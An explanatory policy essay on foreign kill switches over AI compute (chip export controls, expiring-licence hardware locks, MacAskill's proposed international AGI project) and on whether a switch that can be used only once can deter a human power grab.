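# Foreign kill switches over AI compute as a threat that can be carried out only once

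## What is a foreign kill switch over AI compute, and who could hold one?

A foreign kill switch over AI compute is any technical or legal means a government can use to stop the computers that run another country's artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house those chips. The host is the country where the compute is located. The holder is the foreign government, or group of governments, that can shut the compute down. The holder's veto is its right or power to do so, either by using the switch or by withholding consent that the machines need to keep running.

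American legislators mostly think about control over chips with China in mind, and existing laws and tools serve to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. A much smaller group of researchers worries about power grabs, in which officials, soldiers or company leaders use very capable AI to seize power illegitimately in a country whose courts and voters can no longer stop them. A foreign kill switch would be a check on the usurper, who could not arrest or dismiss its holder. But a host that has been shut down once will probably get rid of the equipment, so the holder may be able to use the switch only once.

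### Why control of chips matters

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, through repeated arithmetic. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty on AI development that would require member countries to get approval for any training run above 10^27 operations. An H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 10^15 such operations per second. A single H100 would need 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years, for a run of that size. A hundred thousand of them would need about four months at their peak rate, which no real run sustains. The finished model also needs chips to run on for as long as people use it.

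A thief can copy a model's weights onto a few disks, but a hundred thousand chips fill warehouses and come from a handful of suppliers. Nvidia designs the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from firms such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. MacAskill counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, alongside Taiwan, as essential to the supply chain. These countries and the United States are the natural candidates to hold a kill switch.

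How a holder gets its switch depends on who the host is. If the host imports its chips, the supplier's government can make the switch a condition of sale. But American companies design their own chips, so allies could put a switch inside American data centres only if Washington agreed. They could also withhold chipmaking machines, but that works slowly. The bills now before Congress would all make the United States the holder, whereas MacAskill, who worries about what an American government might do with AGI, treats it as the host.

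### From withheld supplies to locked chips

A holder's weakest option is to stop supplying new chips, or spare parts and software updates for the old ones. The installed chips would keep working, and the host would fall behind only as they failed or aged. Much of current American policy works at this level. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which concerns the machines that make chips. An earlier version of the Match Act would have forbidden firms such as ASML to service restricted machines already in Chinese factories, but the softened version allows it with American permission. This gives the United States a small veto over servicing, but using it would affect data centres only through the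 chips that the factories then failed to make.

An order to a cloud provider, which rents out its data centres' capacity over the internet, works faster. If the provider falls under the holder's law, the holder's government can order it to close a customer's account, and the customer loses access to the machines the same day. The United States is still assembling the legal powers for this. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese firms' rental of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has since stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

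The Commerce Department has meanwhile addressed the same problem through export controls. Since 19 November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, sellers have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that supplies large amounts of computing to companies from countries barred from buying those chips themselves. The rule applies to deliveries and does not switch off machines already running in Malaysia or Singapore.

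A foreign government's order to close cloud accounts binds the company that runs them. But if the data centre is inside the host country, the host's police can enter the building and its government can instruct the local staff to reopen the accounts. A country that places part of its compute abroad gives up that option. It no longer hosts those machines but still depends on them, and the government of the country where they stand can stop them simply by cutting the power. The dependent country could get the machines back only by force. Chinese firms that rent capacity in South-East Asia are already in this position. This kind of kill switch can stop only the share of compute that is abroad, and a government that fears a shutdown will keep that share small.

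The strongest form of kill switch is built into the chip. If every chip needs a cryptographic permission that expires unless someone renews it, whoever controls the renewals can stop chips that the host owns, guards and has hidden. Controlling the building doesn't help the host unless it can bypass the permission check.

### How an expiring licence works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for such a lock. A holder cannot count on getting an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. The chip in Petrie's design therefore stops by default and runs only while it keeps receiving permissions. This is called a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep pressed.

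The lock consists of thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, scattered among the ordinary circuits of the chip. Each block goes through the same cycle on its own:

1. *Request.* The block generates a nonce, a random number that will serve only once, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, the party that holds the signing key.
2. *Signed permission.* The authoriser uses its private key to produce a licence that is valid for that nonce alone, and sends it back. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit.
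3. *Expiry.* A valid licence adds a fixed amount to the block's usage allowance. Every operation takes one unit off again. The allowance always starts at zero when the power comes on.
4. *Stop.* When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the piece of logic under its control. This might be an adder, or a junction that routes data to one side of the chip or the other, and without it the chip's results are faulty.

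The nonce prevents a host from saving an old licence and reusing it. With 128 random bits, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one from an earlier licence at about 10^-25, assuming a million chips renew twice a day for five years. His inputs actually give a figure ten times smaller, which strengthens his point. The public key can check signatures but not produce them, so a host that takes the chip apart finds no secret there that it could use to forge a licence.

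The allowance is measured in operations rather than days, so a holder that refuses to renew has to wait until the chips have used up what remains. A host that sees the refusal coming can save its allowance for its most important work. The length of the wait is a design choice. Short licences let the switch take effect sooner, but they also make accidental interruptions more harmful. Petrie assumes two renewals a day in his calculations, though he also recommends licences that last for days so that a broken network link does not stop legitimate work, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback.

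Using thousands of blocks removes the advantage attackers usually have in computer security, where one hole is enough. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, and do so again on every chip. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about half a per cent of a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. He also suggests mixing several kinds of block, some with no cryptography at all, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the whole chip.

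The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret private project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He treats a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them as the "ambitious" case, and a host government whose leaders have just seized power falls under that case. He adds that a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, and proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for tampering. This risk is serious for a switch over American compute, because the companies that would build the lock are under American law.

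The design has also not been built. Petrie acknowledges that new hardware takes years to develop, and replacing the chips already in use would take even longer. He earlier proposed a lock in firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) that would use security features chips already have. That lock would be quicker to deploy but easier to defeat, because a skilled attacker could concentrate on a single point.

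Petrie leaves open who should decide on licence renewals, but mentions domestic regulators and countries that are party to an international agreement. The second option is the relevant one for a foreign kill switch, and it requires several governments to share one key. Petrie discusses shared keys mainly as a protection against theft. If a licence needs signatures from a quorum of independent parties, a thief can't issue one with a single stolen key. He lists multi-party control over the use of chips as a direction for future work.

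The number of signatures required determines who has a veto. Suppose *n* governments hold keys and *k* of them must sign each licence. Then any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by declining to sign. With nine governments, each has a veto if all nine must sign, but it takes four to stop the chips if six signatures are enough. A high threshold guards better against a usurper who can bribe or frighten some of the holders into signing, but it also lets fewer hostile or careless governments turn everything off, and only one is needed if all must sign. In every version, the holders stop the compute by withholding their signatures, which gives them different incentives than if they had to press a button.

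### MacAskill's international project

MacAskill published the most concrete plan to give foreign governments a switch over American compute in January 2026, through Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He proposes that a coalition of mostly democratic countries develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people do, and more cheaply. He models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

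The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen for their place in the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. All members would agree to train frontier models only within the project or with its approval. The United States would have 52% of the votes, because MacAskill doubts it would join for less, and the other eight founders would share 15%.

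The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so it could make them alone, and the other members could not outvote it. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing the values that developers train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Four founders could therefore block a major decision.

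Voting rules restrain a government only as long as it respects them. Half of the project's data centres would stand in the United States, within reach of its police and army, and the US government would gain most from seizing the project just as it succeeded. MacAskill therefore proposes adding kill switches to the data centres, "which leadership from all founding members have access to", to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI". The switches matter for the American half of the compute, because the other founders could simply turn off the half on their own territory.

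He does not specify how the switches would work or make clear whether any one government could use them alone or only several together. If each of the nine can act alone, the United States has to stay on good terms with every partner, including New Zealand, and each partner has to trust the judgement of all the others. A chip lock like Petrie's with a shared key could implement either version.

A companion measure would protect the model itself by encrypting the weights and distributing parts of the key material among the founders, so that nobody could read the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. In his notes MacAskill names Shamir's secret sharing, a method from the 1970s, as one way to do it. The method hides a secret number in a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. To let any six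 of nine founders recover the key, one draws a random curve of degree five whose value at zero is the key and gives each founder a different point on it. Any six founders can then reconstruct the curve and read off the key, but five points are compatible with every possible key, so five founders who conspire learn nothing about it.

MacAskill makes this part conditional on technical feasibility. It is difficult because chips cannot run a model while its weights are under ordinary encryption, so the weights have to be decrypted inside the data centres at some stage. A government that seized a centre in full operation might find the readable weights there. The encryption is therefore most useful against a thief who takes the stored files, while the kill switch is most useful against a state that takes the machines.

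In the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the footnote on kill switches begins, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." MacAskill then describes a milder variant, which he credits to the researcher Lukas Finnveden. Each founding member would own a fixed fraction of all the chips and could destroy its own at any time if it thought that others were breaking the agreement. The US would find this easier to accept because no foreign government could destroy the American share. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight partners could together destroy 15 chips for every 52 that the US kept. Destruction is also final, so in this variant each partner could carry out its threat only once, even if the host did nothing in response.

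MacAskill presents the proposal as work in progress, does not plan to continue this line of research, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. In another footnote, he writes that he has become more hesitant about an international project since first drafting the text. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems that improve their own software will produce only a muted acceleration, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend. No government has adopted the proposal, but it is worth knowing in detail because few others specify who would hold the switch and over whom.

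### What exists in December 2026

The system the United States is now putting in place mostly tracks chips. News reports about "chip security" tend to confuse tracking with disabling, but knowing where every chip in the world is would not by itself let a government stop any of them from working.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign customers. Until then, operators had used it largely by choice, to monitor the health of their chips. According to the company statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, the requirement applies to "non-US Neocloud providers", the newer firms that specialise in renting AI chips. The software lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce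 Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia told reporters that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalty a provider would face for ignoring it.

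The Chip Security Act would make chip tracking a legal requirement. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 26 March 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). The office expects the bill to cost about $12 million through 2031, which is the budget of a monitoring unit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, quotes the central clauses of the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether they have been illegally diverted. The mechanism may be software, firmware or hardware, but periodic visits by an inspector would also count.

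The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Of the bill's provisions, that study is the most likely to lead to a proposal on disabling chips. According to a July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee, better chip security would let more partner countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork. A government that wanted host countries to accept a real kill switch could offer them the same bargain.

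Eastland reported on 4 December that the last of the congressional leaders whose approval the bill needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, together with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. She did not name her sources, the final text was not yet public, and neither chamber had voted on the finished package. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the bill has a good chance of passing.

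Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop chips without a proper export licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), drawing on an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review, reports that he intends to propose a bill on disabling chips next year. It would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before going online.

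Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the tracking requirements, at a time when the industry's association was publicly calling those requirements untested and possibly unworkable. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, claims that a chip lock is technically impossible also deserve some suspicion, although a lock that a hostile state cannot break is much harder to build than a location check.

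A licensing law of this sort would give the United States the beginnings of a kill switch over every country that imports its chips. The strength of that switch would depend on when the chips check their licences, which Foster has not publicly settled. If a chip checks only when it starts up, a host can keep its machines running through a dispute by not restarting them. If the licence can run out during operation, as in Petrie's design, the host can run them only until the allowance is used up.

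## Why might one use destroy the switch?

Before a shutdown, the host can only guess whether the switch works and whether the holder would use it. Once the chips stop, it knows both. If the holder keeps refusing licences, the host has already lost its compute, so the holder can no longer threaten it with that loss. If the holder relents, the host gets its machines back but has a strong reason to replace them before the next dispute.

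How quickly the threat fades depends on the rebuild time, the time the host needs to replace the lost computing capacity without the holder's help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long a country would need to make its own AI chips or build a data centre among its open research questions. No standard answer exists yet, but figures on construction and chip production now allow rough estimates.

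### Taking over the sites

Closing a cloud account leaves the machines intact, and chips with an expiring licence keep running until their allowance is used up. Either way, police or soldiers will probably arrive at the data centres on the first day to stop anyone from wiping the storage, shipping equipment out or leaving the country with the passwords.

Many governments already have a law they could use to seize foreign-owned compute after a shutdown. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, with only a ministerial order under the 1952 Goods Availability Act. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November after talks with China. A host that seizes foreign property should expect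 the owner's government to look for something to withhold in return.

American law restricts the president more. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government put some customers ahead of others for scarce parts. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who was already removing the limits on his office might well ignore such a ruling, so the courts offer the least protection in the case that worries MacAskill.

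*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) examines four deals between American companies and the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. In most of them, the host country already owns the buildings through a local partner, so it may have little left to seize. Chavez warns that this ownership may ultimately override American influence over the sites. Microsoft's agreement with G42, the Emirati AI company, provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London if one side breaks it. Those penalties probably wouldn't deter a government that had just lost its AI systems from taking over the site.

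The host also needs people who can run the machines. Microsoft operates the cloud software in G42's data centres, so the Emirates would have to replace Microsoft's engineers or persuade them to stay. HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, is expected to own and operate the data centres that Nvidia is equipping for it, so its own staff would keep running them. The AI models are harder to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that even a host that keeps a working copy will fall behind if the foreign provider stops updating it.

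Seizure can therefore undo a closed cloud account, perhaps within days, but not an expired licence.

### Restoring the chips

A state that has the chips can study them for as long as it likes and may eventually defeat their locks. Its own laws don't prevent this. It would break its purchase contracts and the conditions of the export licence, but the usual penalty for that is losing access to the chips, and the state has already lost that access once the switch is used.

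Nobody knows how long it would take to break a lock like Petrie's, because no company has built one and no state has tried to break one. The time would depend mostly on whether the host could free all its chips at once or had to work on them one by one. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip took a technician an hour. A crew of 100 working eight-hour days would then need about six months to free 100,000 chips, but the host would have 800 working chips after the first day and could give them to whoever needed them most.

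An attempt to restore the chips could fail for lack of skilled people, or because the chips are designed to break when someone tampers with them. In Finnveden's variant of MacAskill's plan, partners destroy their own chips, so there would be nothing left to restore. The United States would start with a great advantage over any importing country because the engineers who designed the chips live there.

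### Buying replacements

A lock in the chips leaves the buildings, cooling systems and power lines intact, so the host only has to install new chips, which makes rebuilding much faster. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks large data centres by satellite, assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Putting new chips into an existing hall should take less time.

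A rich state can afford to replace the computing equipment in a data centre that has been switched off, and each month the site sits idle gives it another reason to do so. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated in November 2025 that a data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. At that rate, re-equipping a 100-megawatt site, which is large but no longer at the frontier, would cost about $3 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that such a site can earn nearly $200 million a month when its chips are new, so the replacements would cost about fifteen months of revenue.

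Delivery is a bigger obstacle than price. Suppliers are already making AI chips at close to full capacity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario for expanding European compute, so a host that wants chips quickly has to take them from other buyers. Even when a factory has spare capacity, new production takes months. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip in its model of chip output at the Chinese company Huawei.

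But a host that can still buy from Nvidia could recover quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship computing capacity equal to about 23 million H100 chips in 2026. It estimates that the five data centres with the most compute, all in the United States, have a combined capacity of about 4.4 million H100s. If every chip in those five sites stopped working, about ten weeks of Nvidia's 2026 output would replace the lost capacity.

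If the holder is the United States, however, it will also use export controls to cut the host off from Nvidia, and the host will have to turn to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's figure and less than the capacity of a single American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis. Chinese companies want those chips themselves. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia.

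Judging by China's own data centres, a host that moved to Huawei chips would get less computing from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that cost an estimated $6.4 billion and draws up to 170 megawatts to run the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. The host would also have to trust Beijing not to build in a kill switch of its own.

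### Building data centres and chip factories

A host whose lost compute was abroad has no empty data halls to fill, so it must build new ones. Large sites in Epoch's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the typical time from approval to first operation is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. They assume another year before a 100-megawatt site reaches full capacity. They are much more confident in the American figure than in the others, which rest on a few projects per country.

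An emergency government could beat those averages. It can suspend planning rules, override objections and order utilities to connect its site first, as Emirati officials already do. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, switched on its first 147 megawatts after thirteen months, partly because the state granted a permit for gas turbines within two weeks of the application. But a government cannot produce transformers by decree. North American buyers now wait more than two years on average for a large one, and sometimes five. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. A host could take equipment from other domestic users, but this would cause shortages elsewhere.

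Making the chips takes much longer. TSMC, which has more experience making them than any other company, broke ground on its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. It used its own processes and engineers, bought machines from its usual suppliers and had the American government's support. A host that had just lost the trust of the countries that make the machines would have none of these advantages.

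China has been trying to replace foreign chips with its own for longer than any other country. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, and in 2024 it announced up to $47.5 billion more. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Nor does it expect China to produce advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, before then. The most immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, but only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

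These figures suggest that building a domestic chip industry would take a decade or more. It might take less time for a host that can still import memory and lithography machines, both of which export controls deny to China, but it would probably take longer for a small country that starts without engineers or factories.

### The United States as host

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had around 75% of the world's AI compute in 2025, compared with 14% for China and less than 5% for the European Union. A foreign shutdown would do more damage there than anywhere else, but the United States could also recover better than any other country. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an American government could organise the recovery by giving orders to five boards of directors.

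American technology companies could afford to replace the hardware. Epoch AI covers 96 data centres, most of them American, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. At $30 billion per gigawatt, replacing all the hardware in them would cost about $450 billion, less than the roughly $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies are spending on data centres this year. Nvidia could also leave the lock out of its next chips.

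The allies who held the switch would then have to fall back on withholding supplies, which would take effect sooner for some products than for others. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that nearly all advanced lithography machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, but factories that already have the machines can keep using them. A Dutch refusal would therefore do its damage over years, as parts wore out and new factories stood empty. A South Korean refusal could have an effect within months, because SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the high-bandwidth memory that every leading AI chip needs. The American memory maker, Micron, produces most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan, so Japan would also have some influence over the memory supply.

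Huawei's difficulties suggest that withholding memory works, but also that the target can partly get around it. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to last into 2026. Huawei has also designed a chip that uses slower, more common memory, and chips of that type make up half of this year's production. An American government could use the same workarounds, and it would start with better chips.

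Two further facts weaken the allies' position. Taiwan, which MacAskill leaves out of his founding group, depends on the United States for its defence, so it might keep delivering chips. ASML also depends on the United States, because it builds part of the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. If the Netherlands stopped exports to the United States, Washington could stop ASML from finishing new machines for anyone. The allies would have to weigh the damage to chip production everywhere before starting such a dispute.

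### A Gulf state as host

The UAE could take over its data centres in an afternoon and, at least in peacetime, build new ones faster than almost any other country. War could slow that construction. Iran struck two Amazon data centres there in March 2026, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a scenario in which a long war delays new projects by a year. The country's advantages in land, money and permits also help only with the buildings, and every new Nvidia chip needs an American export licence.

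The preliminary agreement that Chavez describes would allow the Emirates up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, including 400,000 for American companies operating there. The first phase of Stargate UAE, G42's campus in Abu Dhabi, is to hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to Epoch, the type planned for the campus has 6.75 times the peak speed of Huawei's latest chip. The Emirates would need about 675,000 Huawei chips to replace the first phase alone, or 45% of all the chips Huawei will make this year.

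The United States might well still have a working switch over Emirati compute after using it once. It would still control the only large supply of good replacement chips, and could insist that each one come with the same kind of switch. The Emirates could refuse and turn to China, but would then be poorly equipped for years. The Emirati company G42 has already removed its Huawei equipment to satisfy Washington, so it would have to start again with suppliers it had dropped.

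### A European state as host

European countries have less compute to lose. In June 2026, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI now estimates New Carlisle's capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents, or about two weeks of Nvidia's output. Washington could let Europe replace its lost chips very quickly, or keep it from replacing them for years.

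Building new sites would be slow, especially in Germany, where developers wait a long time to connect to a crowded grid. Europe 2031 suggests using old industrial sites in Germany or Poland that still have large grid connections, which would avoid some of the wait. The European Union has also been slow with emergency projects in this field. More than a year after it announced its programme of AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 chips, construction had not begun on any of them.

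Europe has ASML, so it could respond to an American shutdown by withholding the machines on which American chip production depends. But making chips also requires factories, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues place the world's advanced chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. ASML would therefore give Europe bargaining power long before it helped replace any lost compute.

Control of ASML would also help only a usurper in the Netherlands. A usurper in Germany or Poland would not have it, and the Dutch might well side with the holder of the switch. A European usurper's neighbours could refuse him chips, chipmaking machines and spare data-centre capacity all at once.

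### How many uses does a switch have?

After a first shutdown, a second one can stop only the chips that still need the holder's permission. Suppose the host gets its licences back, doubles its compute every year and buys only chips without a lock from then on. The locked chips will make up half of its capacity after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Even a host that did not grow would replace its locked chips within three to six years, because that is how often data centres replace their chips. "Single-use" is shorthand for cases where the host can replace locked chips quickly. If every new chip comes from the holder with a lock in it, the switch remains effective after use.

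A host that cannot rebuild may therefore have to accept the switch a second time. It will resent this and pay a good deal for any alternative, but AI systems that its enemies can turn off may still be better than none. Chinese AI companies have good reason to distrust American suppliers, yet Epoch AI notes that they still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The holder's position is strongest if it can offer the host something better than what the host already has. A government that controls both the switch and the supply of next year's chips can make accepting a new switch a condition of getting them.

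A host might instead get its chips working again within a few days. At $200 million a month, losing a 100-megawatt site for three days costs about $20 million, a small loss to a government in the middle of seizing power. The holder would have made an enemy and shown every other host that the switch can fail. Such a switch would not be useful even once, and since nobody has tested one against a determined state, the holder might learn this only when the host does.

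## When is a threat that can be carried out only once believable?

A kill switch can prevent a power grab without being used if the plotters expect a shutdown and give up. This is called deterrence, and it works only if the plotters believe the threat. A holder that can use its switch only once has a reason to save it for a worse crisis. Plotters who conclude from this that the holder will only protest are often wrong, because they overlook what they would do with the switch once they were in power.

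### Threats that hurt the threatener

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling begins with threats that are easy to believe. A firm's threat to match a competitor's price cut is believable because the firm will want to match it anyway. It is harder to believe a driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way. The crash would hurt him too, and once the other car has failed to yield, he has no reason to ram it.

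Schelling's solution is commitment, which means that the threatener arranges in advance to have to carry out the threat, or to want to. The threatener can sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. Similarly, if a driver visibly speeds up until he can no longer stop in time, only the other driver can avoid a collision.

A threatener can also make a threat believable by staking its reputation, but this suits a single-use switch badly. Schelling points out that staking a reputation works only if there will be later disputes in which it matters. He therefore suggests dividing a large threat into small ones, so that the threatener can show on the first few offences that it will carry them out. A country may not believe a donor that threatens to end all aid, but it will soon believe one that cuts aid a little after every misuse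 of funds. If the first shutdown leads the host to replace its chips, the switch's holder cannot build credibility with that host in this way. The shutdown could build the holder's reputation with other hosts, but it might also lead them to buy their chips elsewhere.

An expiring licence makes commitment easier, because the chips stop unless the country holding the kill switch renews it. That country's parliament could forbid officials to sign licences for any country whose leader has, for example, cancelled an election or dismissed the constitutional court. Schelling recommends tying threats to visible acts like these, even if the line is somewhat arbitrary, and leaving little room for judgement. If the line is vague, both sides will be tempted to agree afterwards that nobody crossed it. But a strict rule could also shut down the chips of a country that cancels an election because of an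 earthquake.

Joint control of the switch can have some of the same effect without any law. Schelling also describes threats that leave something to chance, where even the threatener cannot be sure what will happen. A Cold War crisis, for example, could raise the risk of a nuclear war that neither side wanted. If nine governments must all sign each licence, a usurper has to worry about the least predictable of them. If each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 87%. If six signatures are enough, four governments must refuse to block the licence, and the chance of that is about 9%. Real allies would consult one another, so their refusals would not be independent, but the usurper would still have to satisfy nine governments rather than six.

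### When would the holder act?

A holder that has not committed itself in advance will decide only when the time comes whether to carry out its threat. Older theories of nuclear deterrence had trouble explaining this decision. They often compared a nuclear stand-off to Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The political scientist Frank Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, objects that this approach treats states as rational when they give in to a threat but irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. Zagare and Kilgour (2009), in *Credibility and deterrence*, reject threats that rest on a state's supposed ability to commit itself to irrational acts, and count a threat as credible only if the threatener would find it rational to carry it out.

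By that standard, a threatened shutdown is credible if a holder that sees a grab under way would rather refuse the licences than keep signing them. Five quantities decide this:

- *H* is the harm to the holder if the grab succeeds.
- *q* is the chance that a shutdown stops the grab.
- *K* is the cost of acting, for example through retaliation or the loss of AI services that the holder's own firms buy from the host.
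- *V* is the future value of an unused switch.
- *s* is the chance that the switch survives if the holder lets the grab go ahead.

If the holder does nothing, it suffers *H* but may still have a working switch, so its position is worth −*H* + *s* × *V*. If it acts, it pays *K*, still suffers *H* with probability 1 − *q*, and has used up the switch. Its position is then worth −*K* − (1 − *q*) × *H*. Acting is the better choice when

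*q* × *H* > *K* + *s* × *V*.

The left side is the expected harm that a shutdown prevents. The right side is the holder's loss from acting plus whatever future value it gives up by using the switch now. If *H* = 100, *q* = 0.5, *K* = 10 and *V* = 60, a shutdown prevents 50 points of harm on average and the holder loses 10 + 60*s*, so it acts only if *s* is below two-thirds. The loss is 70 if the switch is certain to survive an unopposed power grab, so the holder saves it, and 10 if the usurper is certain to remove it, so the holder acts.

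The fear of wasting a kill switch restrains its holder only if the switch would survive unused. If plotters plan to remove the switch as soon as they take power, the holder will lose it even without using it, which makes the threat more believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that some threats are persuasive without any special effort, while others "are bound to look like bluffs". Nobody doubted, for example, that Britain would defend its own beaches. A holder about to lose its switch is in a somewhat similar position, because it has little left to protect by waiting.

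Even a switch that is sure to survive is worth saving only if it will be more useful later. In the example, using it now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 points. A holder that valued the unused switch at less than 40 would use it whatever the plotters intended. Valuing it at 60 makes sense only if the holder expects worse threats later, or expects the unused switch to keep deterring plotters.

Sensible plotters would try to persuade the holder that *s* is high. They could keep the inspectors in place, reaffirm the treaty and go on requesting licences as before. But Schelling notes that a promise needs backing. A company can borrow partly because its lenders can sue it, and a usurper who has just overruled his own courts cannot offer that security. His promise is believable mainly if he cannot replace the chips.

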